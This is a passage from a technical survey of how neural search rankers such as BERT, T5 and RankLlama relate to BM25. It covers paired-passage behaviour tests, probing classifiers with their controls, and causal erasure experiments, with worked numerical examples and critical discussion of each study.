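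Völske and colleagues found a likely cause. The term-frequency axioms compare documents of equal length, and only about 7% of pairs in the Robust04 news collection met that condition, even with a tolerance of 10%. The length axiom LNC1 applied to 9%. The rules that matter most to BM25 therefore didn't apply to most pairs.

In a further experiment, adding the preferences of the other classical models to the 20 axioms let the classifier predict any classical model's ordering more than 99% of the time, but improved its predictions for neural rankers only moderately. The classical formulas are therefore nearly interchangeable, while neural rankers order many pairs using criteria that the formulas lack.

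Researchers have since also used axioms to construct inputs. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) used them to locate ranking concepts in particular components of a model. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) patched activations between passages that differed by one added word.

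### Measuring preferences with ABNIRML

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, dropped the idea that a ranker ought to obey a rule and simply measured which passages it favours. Their framework, whose name stands for "Analyzing the Behavior of Neural IR Models", can test any property for which someone can supply pairs. For a query q, a ranker R and two passages d1 and d2, the effect is:

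- +1 if R(q, d1) − R(q, d2) > δ
- −1 if R(q, d1) − R(q, d2) < −δ
- 0 otherwise

The threshold δ is meant to exclude differences too small to change a ranking. The result for a whole test is the average effect over all pairs, between −1 and +1. Here is an invented example with five pairs and δ = 0.2:

| Pair | Score of d1 | Score of d2 | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 6.00 | +1.50 | +1 |
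| 2 | 4.40 | 4.00 | +0.40 | +1 |
| 3 | 6.10 | 6.00 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 3.00 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.90 | −0.90 | −1 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 5 = +0.20. With δ = 0 it would be +0.60, because pairs 3 and 4 would also count as wins for d1. The average equals the share of pairs that d1 wins minus the share that d2 wins, so it would also be +0.20 if d1 won 60% of the pairs and d2 won the other 40%. It doesn't measure how far the differences exceeded the threshold.

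MacAvaney and colleagues obtained their pairs in three ways. Like Câmara and Hauff before them, they matched passages from existing test collections that were equal in one measured property and different in another. These passages are natural text, but they may also differ in properties that weren't measured. They also edited passages, for example by shuffling the words, which controls the difference tightly but produces text that no one would write. Finally, they took pairs from datasets made for other purposes, such as clumsy sentences paired with corrections by fluent speakers. These pairs are natural and closely matched but come without search queries, so the researchers often had to use a phrase that occurs in both texts as the query.

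They tested eleven models on TREC 2019 and on ANTIQUE, a collection of 200 open-ended questions with graded answers. The model closest to the rankers discussed so far is a BERT-base cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. Another is a cross-encoder built on the large version of T5, a Google language model that generates text. Its score depends on how likely the model is to output "true" rather than "false" after reading the query and the passage.

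### Relevance and repeated query words

The matched pairs give the clearest contrast between BM25 and the neural rankers. These are the results for TREC 2019, where a positive number means that the ranker favoured the passage with more of the property in the first column:

| Differs | Equal in both passages | BM25 | BERT | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Term frequency | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
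| Relevance | Length | +0.40 | +0.58 | +0.66 |
| Term frequency | Relevance | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.42 |
| Term frequency | Length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.53 |
| Length | Relevance | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

When two passages contained each query word equally often, BM25 could separate them only by length, so it could not identify the more relevant one. BERT favoured the more relevant passage in many more pairs than not, and T5-large did so even more often. On ANTIQUE, the scores were −0.07 for BM25, +0.23 for BERT and +0.46 for T5-large. Counting exact matches cannot produce the BERT and T5-large results, but counting related words or recognising answers could, because the test controls for neither.

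The third row shows the opposite case. Between passages with the same relevance grade, BERT still favoured the one with more query words (+0.41), about half as strongly as BM25 did. This is evidence that BERT does not disregard exact matches, but it probably overstates their direct effect. There are only four relevance grades, so the passage with more query words may well be closer to the topic than another with the same grade.

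The fourth row is almost the same test as TFC1, on which DistilBERT agreed with the axiom 61% of the time. On ABNIRML's scale, without a threshold, 61% right and 39% wrong would be +0.22. MacAvaney and colleagues measured +0.54 for BERT. They tested a full-size BERT on short passages, while Câmara and Hauff tested DistilBERT, a compressed version, on long web documents. They also drew their pairs from passages that human assessors had graded, many of them plainly non-relevant, while Câmara and Hauff drew theirs from the top 100 results of a word-counting model. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Both results are above chance, so neither supports the conclusion that BERT learned nothing about term frequency.

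Re-rankers built on newer large language models also depart from word counting. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) tested whether three of them amount to a better BM25 by giving them fixed sets of texts on one topic. The re-rankers ordered the texts differently from BM25 and differed from one another in how they treated redundant texts.

### Edited passages

In the next table, a negative number means the ranker favoured the original passage, and a positive number means it favoured the edited version. Each cell gives the TREC 2019 result first and the ANTIQUE result second.

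| Edit | BM25 | BERT | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 0.00 / +0.04 | −0.38 / −0.61 | −0.76 / −0.75 |
| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.13 / −0.17 | −0.14 / −0.22 |
| Only prepositions shuffled | +0.01 / +0.05 | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.31 / −0.36 |
| Common misspellings | −0.23 / −0.32 | −0.09 / −0.40 | −0.27 / −0.40 |
| Likely queries added | +0.34 / +0.34 | −0.22 / −0.42 | −0.60 / −0.68 |
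| Non-relevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 / +0.25 | +0.26 / +0.08 | +0.27 / +0.30 |

Shuffling whole sentences lowered BERT's scores much less than shuffling words did. The remaining drop may occur because BERT responds to the flow of the argument, or because it favours passages that open with the answer. Shuffling only the prepositions can turn "flights from Oslo to Rome" into "flights to Oslo from Rome", which reverses the meaning. On TREC 2019, BERT showed practically no preference between the original passages and those with shuffled prepositions. Few of those queries can have depended on a preposition, which may explain the result. But T5-large responded to the same edits, so not all cross-encoders are this insensitive to them.

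MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that word-counting models handle typos better than trained neural rankers. In their results, however, misspellings harmed BERT less than they harmed the word-counting model BM25 on TREC 2019, but more on ANTIQUE.

The added queries came from a T5 model that predicts which questions a passage might answer. Search engineers use this technique to help BM25, and it helped here because the new text repeats important words and adds synonyms. But BERT and T5-large gave the longer passages lower scores. A ranker that only counted query words and related terms, with a mild length penalty, should have scored many of them higher. Here the neural rankers seem to have responded to the form of the text, which changes abruptly from a passage to a string of questions.

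In the last row, adding a non-relevant sentence raised the score for both neural rankers. MacAvaney and colleagues warn that website owners could therefore gain from padding their pages. This result needs some caution, because many of the sentences added on ANTIQUE must have contained words from the query. A sentence without any query words can only lower a passage's BM25 score, since it adds length and no matches, yet BM25 favoured the padded passages on that dataset. Those sentences were on topic, even though they were non-relevant by the assessors' standard.

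*Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, 2024) separated the two cases by inserting text into the top 100 BM25 passages for each TREC 2019 query and computing the ABNIRML score with δ = 0. It tested monoT5, a T5 cross-encoder, but not a plain BERT cross-encoder. Text from passages about other queries lowered monoT5's scores, with an effect of −0.30 at the end of the passage and −0.66 at the beginning (in the sign convention of the table above). Text from passages that assessors had judged non-relevant or merely related to the same query raised them, with an effect of +0.43 at the end and +0.11 at the beginning. So monoT5 scores a passage higher when text on the topic is added, even if that text doesn't answer the question, and lower when the added text is on another subject.

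That penalty is small in practice. Unrelated text at the end moved a passage down by about 2 places in monoT5's ranking and by 18 in BM25's. Parry and colleagues suggest that attention carries some of a relevant sentence's effect over to the text that follows it. Their results fit this idea, but the researchers did not intervene inside the model to test it. They also had a language model write advertisements that mentioned each passage's topic. Placed at the end, these moved a passage down by fewer than two places on average, compared with nearly five for a stock advertisement.

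### Why a shuffled passage loses while shuffled rankings stay good

ABNIRML compares a shuffled passage with its own original, while Rau and Kamps compared shuffled passages with each other. BERT's scores of −0.38 and −0.61 for shuffled words therefore don't necessarily contradict Rau and Kamps's finding that word order hardly matters for ranking.

Suppose shuffling lowers the score of passage a by loss(a) and the score of passage b by loss(b). The paired test registers an effect whenever a loss exceeds δ. In a list where every passage is shuffled, a stays ahead of b as long as

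R(q, a) − R(q, b) > loss(a) − loss(b)

The part of the loss that both passages share cancels out. An invented example for one query:

| Passage | Score, natural | Score, shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| On the topic, no answer | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Off the topic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The ranker scores all three shuffled passages below their originals, so the ABNIRML score is −1, the lowest possible. It still puts the shuffled passages in perfect order, so nDCG doesn't change.

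The real ranker falls between these extremes. When Rau and Kamps shuffled the test passages of a normally trained BERT, nDCG@10 dropped by 17 points but stayed above BM25's, so shuffling must have lowered some passages' scores more than others, enough to disturb the ranking but not destroy it. Their near-perfect result came from a ranker trained on shuffled text, and nobody has run ABNIRML's tests on that model. An ordinarily trained ranker could still respond to word order even though one trained on shuffled text can manage without it.

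The effect of scrambling also varied more between passages than one might assume from the negative scores. A score of −0.38 on TREC 2019 means that the share of passages that lost by more than δ was 38 percentage points larger than the share that gained by more than δ. At most 69% of passages can therefore have lost by that much, so at least 31% had no meaningful loss when their words were completely scrambled. In a live search engine, where garbled pages compete with well-written ones, the penalty on the other passages would directly affect the ranking.

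The source of this sensitivity to word order is less clear. MacAvaney and colleagues attribute it to training for ranking, because a BERT-style model trained only to compare sentences barely reacted to shuffling (−0.06 and −0.10). Rau and Kamps found that ranking training makes BERT's [CLS] vector slightly less sensitive to word order. These findings may not conflict, because Rau and Kamps started from pretrained BERT, while the other model had already been trained to compare sentences, which may have removed much of its sensitivity. A change in the [CLS] vector also doesn't necessarily change the score.

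### Style, summaries and swapped answers

Rankers can give different scores to two passages with the same meaning. Across 3,421 pairs of paraphrases, the two scores differed by more than δ in 82% of pairs for BERT, 88% for T5-large and 60% for BM25. A ranker that relied on meaning alone would score paraphrases nearly the same. But the paraphrases also differ in length and wording, so MacAvaney and colleagues tested particular aspects of style. Positive numbers mean the ranker favoured the version named in the first column.

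| Version | BM25 | BERT | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, against clumsy | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Formal, against informal | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Simplified, against original | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Neutral, against biased | +0.31 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Summary, against full article (BBC) | +0.66 | +0.49 | +0.07 |
| Summary, against full article (CNN) | +0.37 | +0.16 | −0.54 |
| Summary, against full article (Daily Mail) | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.58 |

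Fluency, formality and simplicity have small effects on BERT's rankings compared with relevance or term frequency. This is reassuring, because BERT could plausibly have used them as shortcuts. BM25 appears to favor simple and neutral prose, but this is probably an effect of length, since editors who simplify a sentence or remove bias tend to shorten it. The results for summaries vary too much between newspapers to reflect a general preference for short text. The three newspapers write their summaries differently, and a summary may or may not repeat words from the headline, which served as the query.

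The last test comes closest to measuring whether a ranker recognises a correct answer. MacAvaney and colleagues took questions with known answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset and replaced the answer in each passage with another of the same type and length. For "who wrote Dracula", they might replace "Bram Stoker" with "Mary Shelley". The rest of the passage stayed the same, so the ranker could not use word overlap, style or length to tell the two versions apart.

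BERT showed almost no tendency to rank true answers higher, with scores from −0.02 for people to +0.09 for countries and cities. T5-large tended to rank the true answer higher in every category, with scores from +0.14 for people to +0.38 for organisations. MacAvaney and colleagues infer that T5 uses facts it learned in pretraining. This is plausible, but word association could also explain the result. Word Mover's Distance, one of the simplest models they tested, only adds up distances between fixed word vectors, yet it also tended to rank true answers higher, with scores from +0.16 to +0.34. "Dracula" and "Stoker" often occur together in text, so their vectors are close. A ranker could use this kind of association to rank the right name higher without representing the fact that Stoker wrote the book.

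This BERT ranker scores a passage with a wrong name where the answer should be as high as a passage with the correct name. It may still be able to detect whether a passage offers an answer, since both versions offer one.

### How far the numbers depend on the threshold and on chance

MacAvaney and colleagues set the threshold δ separately for each model, because models score on different scales. They re-ranked the TREC 2019 passages and used the median gap between neighbouring scores in the top-ten lists. A difference above δ would be enough to swap two neighbours about half the time. When they varied δ, the order of the models was generally stable around this value, though some scores drifted. With very small thresholds, the results for BM25 were sometimes unstable.

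The sign of an effect is safer evidence than its size when comparing models, because δ depends on the gaps between each model's top ten scores. Parry and colleagues note that monoT5 gives very similar scores to all the passages it rates as relevant. Its δ may therefore be tiny compared with the full range of its scores, and more differences would then count as effects. This could explain part of the contrast between −0.76 for T5-large and −0.38 for BERT on shuffled words.

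The large numbers of pairs can also mislead. The comparison of term frequency at equal relevance on TREC 2019 used 303,058 pairs, but these came from only 43 queries and about 9,260 judged passages, so each passage appeared in about 65 pairs on average. The significance tests treated the pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than 43 queries justify.

Chance in training also affects the results. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT ranker five times with different random seeds and repeated all the tests. Scores varied least for the matched pairs, with an average standard deviation of 0.035, compared with 0.112 for edited passages and 0.095 for borrowed datasets. The preference for text without punctuation and common words such as "the" ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, so one copy of the ranker favoured the stripped text about as strongly as another favoured the original.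 For CNN articles, one copy favoured the summaries (+0.15) and another the full text (−0.42). BERT's scores of +0.08 for an added sentence on ANTIQUE and −0.09 for typos on TREC 2019 are both smaller than the typical variation between seeds, whereas its scores for shuffled words are three to five times the size of that variation.

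## What classifiers trained on each layer can read out

ABNIRML's comparisons do not explain why BERT ranks passages with more query words higher. One of BERT's layers may hold something like a count of those words, or another quantity that usually rises with the count. Researchers use probes to look for such quantities.

### Training a probe and checking it

To test whether layer six of a ranker contains the BM25 score of a query-passage pair, researchers freeze the ranker's weights, run thousands of pairs through it, and record the vectors that layer six produces. They then train a probe, a separate model that predicts each pair's BM25 score from these vectors, and test it on new pairs. Repeating this for every layer shows where the score is easiest to predict. They also need a baseline, such as the same probe trained on random vectors or on the layers of a BERT model not trained for ranking.

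A probe can predict BM25 scores even if BERT hasn't computed them. The words of the query and passage almost entirely determine a BM25 score, so a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to calculate it from BERT's input vectors, before any layer has run.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between its two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

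selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still presents the same measure. Hewitt and Liang tried it on ELMo, a language model older than BERT, with probes that predict each word's part of speech (all figures in per cent or percentage points):

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
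| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any labelling. The choice of measure can change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but its second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

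When a probe predicts a number instead of a class, researchers can shuffle the target values among the examples and compare the errors, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does. Random labels are an imperfect control, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's success on random labels can only be due to the probe. Even arbitrary labels are easy to learn from a vector that very clearly identifies its word.

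Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured instead how much effort a probe needs. Imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The first small block of labels goes out without any help and costs log₂ C bits per label, where C is the number of classes. The sender then trains a probe on the labels sent so far, uses its predictions to encode the next block, retrains, and continues until all N labels are out. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. The total is the description length, and a relative version makes different tasks comparable:

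compression = N × log₂ C / description length

With 40,000 pairs and ten classes, sending the labels without a probe takes about 132,900 bits. If the probes typically give the correct class a probability of one half, each label takes one bit, the total is about 40,000 bits, and compression is 3.3. A useless probe has a compression of about 1. A probe that predicts well only after seeing most of the data uses many bits on the early blocks, so compression is higher when the information is easy to extract.

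### Four properties in two BERT rankers

In *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to every layer of two cross-encoders fine-tuned from BERT-base, one to rank MS MARCO passages and the other to rank longer documents. For comparison, they also probed the original BERT-base and a set of random vectors. Their probe was a small neural network that first pools the token vectors, and they trained it on 40,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. They sorted BM25 scores and similarity scores into ten classes each, because description length requires classes.

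| Property | Source of the labels | Most readable layer | Easier to read after ranking training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | BM25 score of the pair | 5 or 6 | Yes, markedly in the passage ranker |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine between averaged word vectors of query and passage | 4 | Slightly |
| Coreference | Software that links a name in the query ("trump") to mentions in the passage ("the former president") | 6 | Yes |
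| Named entities | Software that tags names of people, places and so on | 4 | No |

BM25 information increased up to layer 5 or 6, declined slowly until layer 11 and fell sharply in layer 12. The three models differed little in accuracy, but compression was clearly higher for the passage ranker. So BERT already contains much of the information needed to predict a BM25 score before it learns to rank, and ranking training makes that information easier to extract. The named-entity result matches an earlier finding by Yixing Fan and colleagues (2021) that rankers became better at detecting synonyms and worse at identifying entities.

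Wallat and colleagues suggest that the later layers encode other information more strongly, possibly built from these simpler properties, but they leave open what the ranker finally uses. The drop at layer 12 may simply come from their probe, which pools the vectors of many tokens. In the last layer, only the [CLS] vector affects the score, so ranking training does nothing to make the other final vectors preserve information.

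The similarity labels may be unreliable because they come from GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector. Câmara and Hauff blamed averages of such vectors for BERT's apparent failure on the semantic axiom. A probe that predicts these labels shows that a layer tracks the general vocabulary of the two texts, which is much less than their meaning. The probe is also a neural network with a hidden layer, the type that did worst in Hewitt and Liang's check, and Wallat and colleagues ran no control task. Comparisons between models that share a probe are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

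They also tried to turn the results into a better ranker. During training, they added a second task, such as predicting the BM25 score, and attached it to a chosen layer while the ranking task stayed on layer 12. These are some of the resulting nDCG@10 scores:

| Added task | Layer | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| BM25 score | 5 | 0.682 | 0.680 |
| BM25 score | 6 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
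| BM25 score | 12 | 0.659 | 0.668 |
| Named entities | 4 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Named entities | 12 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Semantic similarity | 4 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Semantic similarity | 12 | 0.669 | 0.683 |

On both test sets, attaching the BM25 task to the layers where the probe had found the most BM25 information helped a little, and attaching it to the last layer hurt. Semantic similarity showed no clear pattern. The largest gain came from named entities, the one property that ranking training had not strengthened. That gain was also the only statistically significant change among the study's 18 comparisons on nDCG@10, and chance alone would produce about one at the 5% level. Significant gains were more common on other measures. For example, average precision on TREC 2020 rose from 0.446 to 0.460 with the BM25 task at layer 6. The experiment is a reasonable hint for people who train rankers,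 but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary ranker does, because the added task changes the model.

### Word rarity in BERT's vectors

To predict a BM25 score well, a probe needs some information about how rare each word is, which no single passage reveals. To test whether BERT's token vectors contain this information, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, ran MS MARCO queries through the model and trained a linear probe to predict each token's inverse document frequency (IDF) from its vector. They then measured the correlation between predicted and true values.

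When a linear probe predicted each token's IDF from BERT's input vectors, before the first layer, the correlation was about 0.97. GloVe and Word2Vec, which both give each word one fixed vector, reached 0.948 and 0.783. Random vectors gave only 0.036, which largely rules out the possibility that the probe was memorising each token's IDF. It could in principle have done so, as with the labels of a control task, because a token's IDF is the same wherever the token occurs. But random vectors also identify each token, so a probe that relied on memorising should have done well with them too.

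The correlation then falls with each layer. Choi and colleagues compared plain BERT with two versions trained for ranking as ColBERT models. ColBERT, a relative of the bi-encoder, keeps a vector for every token and compares query and passage tokens only at the end. One version was trained with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with prefix-tuning, a lighter form of training that was known to give better rankings.

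| Layer | Plain BERT | ColBERT, fine-tuned | ColBERT, prefix-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| 12 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.895 |

After ranking training, the model lost less of this information between its lower and upper layers. The training also changed which tokens [CLS] attends to. In the last layer of plain BERT, no head's attention had a correlation with IDF above 0.08, and most correlations were negative, meaning those heads attended more to common tokens. After ranking training, two of the twelve heads had correlations between 0.44 and 0.53, so their output is roughly an average of the query's tokens weighted by rarity. The correlations for most of the other heads became more negative.

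Askari and colleagues improved a cross-encoder by writing BM25's score into its input. If BERT's input vectors already contain information about word rarity, a lack of that information seems a less likely reason for the gain, though the model might still use the information poorly.

Choi and colleagues caution that their result does not show that a ranker calculates or uses IDF. Rankings did not improve when they added a training penalty meant to keep IDF readable in the upper layers, which gives some support to this caution. They also studied only queries on their own and did not test a cross-encoder. The evidence that a small cross-encoder uses IDF is stronger, because *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) reports that editing IDF information in the model's input vectors changes how much a term counts.

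### Query coverage and BM25 in larger rankers

RankLlama is a ranker made by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 2 on MS MARCO. Llama is a decoder, so each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the score comes from the last token instead of [CLS]. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 77.4 out of 100 in nDCG@10 on TREC 2020. In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, first posted in 2024, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025) probed this version, the 13-billion-parameter one, and two similar rankers of their own, trained from Llama 3.1 and Pythia.

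They took 500 MS MARCO queries with the top 100 BM25 passages for each, averaged each layer's activations over all tokens, and fitted a linear regression for one property at a time. They used a penalty that pushes most of the regression's weights to zero, so that only a few neurons contribute. The measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared deviations from the mean)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The properties came from a standard list of features for older ranking systems.

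| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Number and share of query words that occur in the passage | R² between 0.95 and 0.98 in all four rankers |
| Average TF of the query words, divided by passage length | R² above 0.85 |
| Variance of TF × IDF across the query words | R² above 0.85 |
| Sum and maximum of TF × IDF; passage length | R² below 0.1 in RankLlama 7B's last layer |
| BM25 score | No clear linear trace |

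The properties that the classifiers could read out became more prominent from the first layer to the last. So a ranker that beats BM25 by almost 30 points linearly encodes an accurate count of how many query words the passage covers. This fits the paired-document tests, in which neural rankers favoured passages with more query words when relevance was equal.

The missing BM25 score is harder to interpret, because Chowdhury and colleagues computed IDF from the 100 passages retrieved for each query rather than from the full collection. BM25 selects passages that contain the query's words, so a word may easily occur in 90 of the 100. The standard formula then gives an IDF of log(10.5 / 90.5), or about −2.2, for a word whose IDF in the full collection could be 9. This value also depends on 99 passages that are not in the model's input. A ranker could therefore compute ordinary BM25 scores perfectly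 and still fail this test. However, classifiers could read out the variance of TF × IDF, which uses the same IDF, so the way IDF was computed cannot fully explain the missing BM25 score.

Averaging over tokens may have hidden some other properties. An average preserves rates, such as occurrences per token, much better than totals, such as passage length. The readable TF feature is a rate, while most of the unreadable ones are totals or maxima. Chowdhury and colleagues got similar results when they took the maximum over tokens, but a maximum doesn't preserve totals either. They also interpret a negative R² as a negative correlation between the property and the activations, but it only means that the probe predicted worse than always guessing the property's mean would have.

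Queries shared between the training and test sets could have inflated the high scores. Chowdhury and colleagues describe splitting their data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, but don't mention keeping all the passages for one query in the same set. If they didn't, the probe could recognise a query from training and use its length as a clue, since long queries have more words to cover.

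Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the probes on scientific documents and on duplicate questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and most results for the 7B model held. In the 13B model, the probes could read out passage length and summed TF on MS MARCO but not on the new data, which they take as a sign of overfitting. They also used a gradient-based attribution method to estimate how much the neurons found by the probes contribute to ranking quality. The groups of neurons ranked in the 95th percentile for 79 of 100 query-passage pairs in the 7B model and for 84 of 100 in the 13B model. These neurons therefore matter for the ranking, but because a neuron can carry several kinds of information at once, the result doesn't show that the probed property is the one that matters.

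*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined how training changes RankLlama. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, so researchers can keep or omit the additions in chosen layers. Most of the gain in ranking quality came from a small set of middle layers. In those layers, training also increased attention to rare words and attention between query and passage, and combinations of the two predicted the gains better than either alone. The properties in Chowdhury's study were most readable near the end of the network, so the most readable layer need not be the one where ranking training has its main effect. The 2026 study describes its account as correlational too.

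### Present in the vectors, but perhaps unused

The main objection to these results is that a ranker may not use the information a probe can extract. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that are irrelevant to the model's task. In the Wallat study, for example, plain BERT's layers contained BM25 information although the model had never learned to rank. Among dense retrievers, *MultiContrievers* (2024) found that the amount of extractable information usually correlates poorly with benchmark performance.

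Two studies from 2026 found useful information that a model's own output leaves out. *Latent Terms* (2026) decomposed the internal vectors of dense retrievers into thousands of sparse features, treated these as words, and scored them with BM25. This could give better results than the same model's usual vector comparison.

In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) asked six general-purpose language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to grade the TREC 2020 passages. They trained linear probes to predict the human relevance grades from the models' activations just before each answer, keeping all passages for a query in the same data split. The probes did poorly on early layers and best on middle to late ones. The table compares agreement with the human assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), when any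 grade above zero counts as relevant.

| Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.346 | 0.185 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.379 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.331 | 0.193 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.354 | 0.381 |

For the first three models, the probe agreed with the assessors much better than the written answer did. Calibration probably explains part of the difference. Aya gave the top grade to 37% of the passages, while the assessors gave it to under 6%, and a probe trained on human grades learns the right proportions. Ranking depends only on the order of the passages, so generous grading alone would not harm it. With a stricter definition of relevance, the written answers of all three Qwen models agreed with the assessors better than their probes did, so a linear probe on a single layer does not always capture all the information behind an answer.

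Only an intervention can settle whether a model uses a property. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) calls probing by intervention causal probing, as opposed to correlational probing. Elazar's amnesic probing was an early version.

### Erasing properties from a bi-encoder

Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, brought the method to search. Their model was TCT-ColBERT, which, despite its name, is an ordinary bi-encoder with one vector per text, built on a 12-layer BERT. They tested the four properties from the 2023 study, with similarity labels from a newer sentence-embedding model, and two others. One was the type of question, such as whether it asks for a person, a place or a number. The other was term importance, as measured by the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight:

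weight(t) = log [ p(t | R) × p(not t | not R) / ( p(not t | R) × p(t | not R) ) ]

Here p(t | R) is the probability that a relevant passage contains the word t. A word that occurs in 80% of the relevant passages and 1% of the others has a weight of log(0.8 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.01)), or about 6.

For each layer, they first trained a probe to confirm that the property was readable. Then they calculated the direction along which the property varies and removed that component from every vector. In two dimensions, suppose the property varies along (0.6, 0.8). The vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 in this direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is zero, so a linear probe can no longer read the property. For properties with classes, they used an iterative procedure that can remove several directions. Removing one was enough for coreference, and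 removing four was enough for question type. For named entities they stopped at eight, with some information still readable. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, which hardly affected the probes.

Finally, they put the altered vectors back into one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured nDCG on the TREC queries.

| Property | Most readable layer | Effect of removal on retrieval |
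|---|---|---|
| Term importance | 7 | Harmful, most at layers 9 and 10 |
| BM25 score | 9 | Harmful, most at layers 9 and 10 |
| Question type | 10 | Harmful, most around layers 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | 4, but nearly level throughout | Harmful at almost every layer |
| Semantic similarity | 8 | No substantial effect |
| Coreference | 4 | No substantial effect |

Classifiers could read out semantic similarity and coreference, but the model apparently used neither, a possibility that critics of probing had warned about. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand conclude that the model seems to rely more on lexical than semantic matching. That conclusion is surprising for a bi-encoder, which scores a passage by the similarity between two learned vectors, and the design of their study gives a reason to doubt it.

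The probe's input was the average of the query's vector q and the passage's vector p. A linear probe with weights w and constant b therefore predicts

w · (q + p) / 2 + b = (w · q) / 2 + (w · p) / 2 + b

The query and the passage contribute separately to the probe's prediction. If the probe predicts a higher similarity for a passage about cats than for one about dogs when the query is about cats, it must do the same when the query is about dogs, so it cannot measure how well a particular passage matches a particular query. It can still do better than chance because some texts generally have higher scores than others. BM25 scores, for example, tend to be high for long queries with rare words. The direction that Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand removed as "semantic similarity" therefore captures which texts tend to be similar to whatever they are paired with, and removing it leaves semantic matching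 intact. Similarly, removing "BM25" may do harm because it removes information about word rarity rather than about matching. The results for question type and named entities don't have this problem, since these are properties of a single text.

The experiment has other limits. A non-linear probe could still predict term importance almost as well after its removal as before, so later layers might have recovered it. The experiment used a random control for probe accuracy but not for retrieval, where it compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. It also removed eight directions for named entities but only one for BM25, which could explain why removing named entities did harm in nearly every layer.

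Removing any property from the last layer had only a small effect. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand suggest that the model has already transformed the information by then. The final vector also has hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few may make little difference. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased chosen attributes from finished document embeddings and found no loss in nDCG@10 on legal and news retrieval.

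In the bi-encoder, BM25 was most readable at layer 9 and semantic similarity at layer 8, compared with about layers 5 and 4 in the 2023 cross-encoders. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand hypothesize that a bi-encoder has to preserve this information for longer because it compares the query and passage only after the last layer. The two studies also used different probes, token pooling methods and similarity labels, so the architecture may not fully explain the difference.

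In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues judge interventions by how thoroughly they change the target property and how little they disturb everything else, and find a tradeoff between the two. An earlier version, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024), reports that methods that erase a property are far less thorough than methods that change it to a different value. Patching is closer to the second kind, and researchers don't need a probe to find a direction to remove, because the new activation comes from another real input.

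## A BM25-like computation inside a MiniLM ranker

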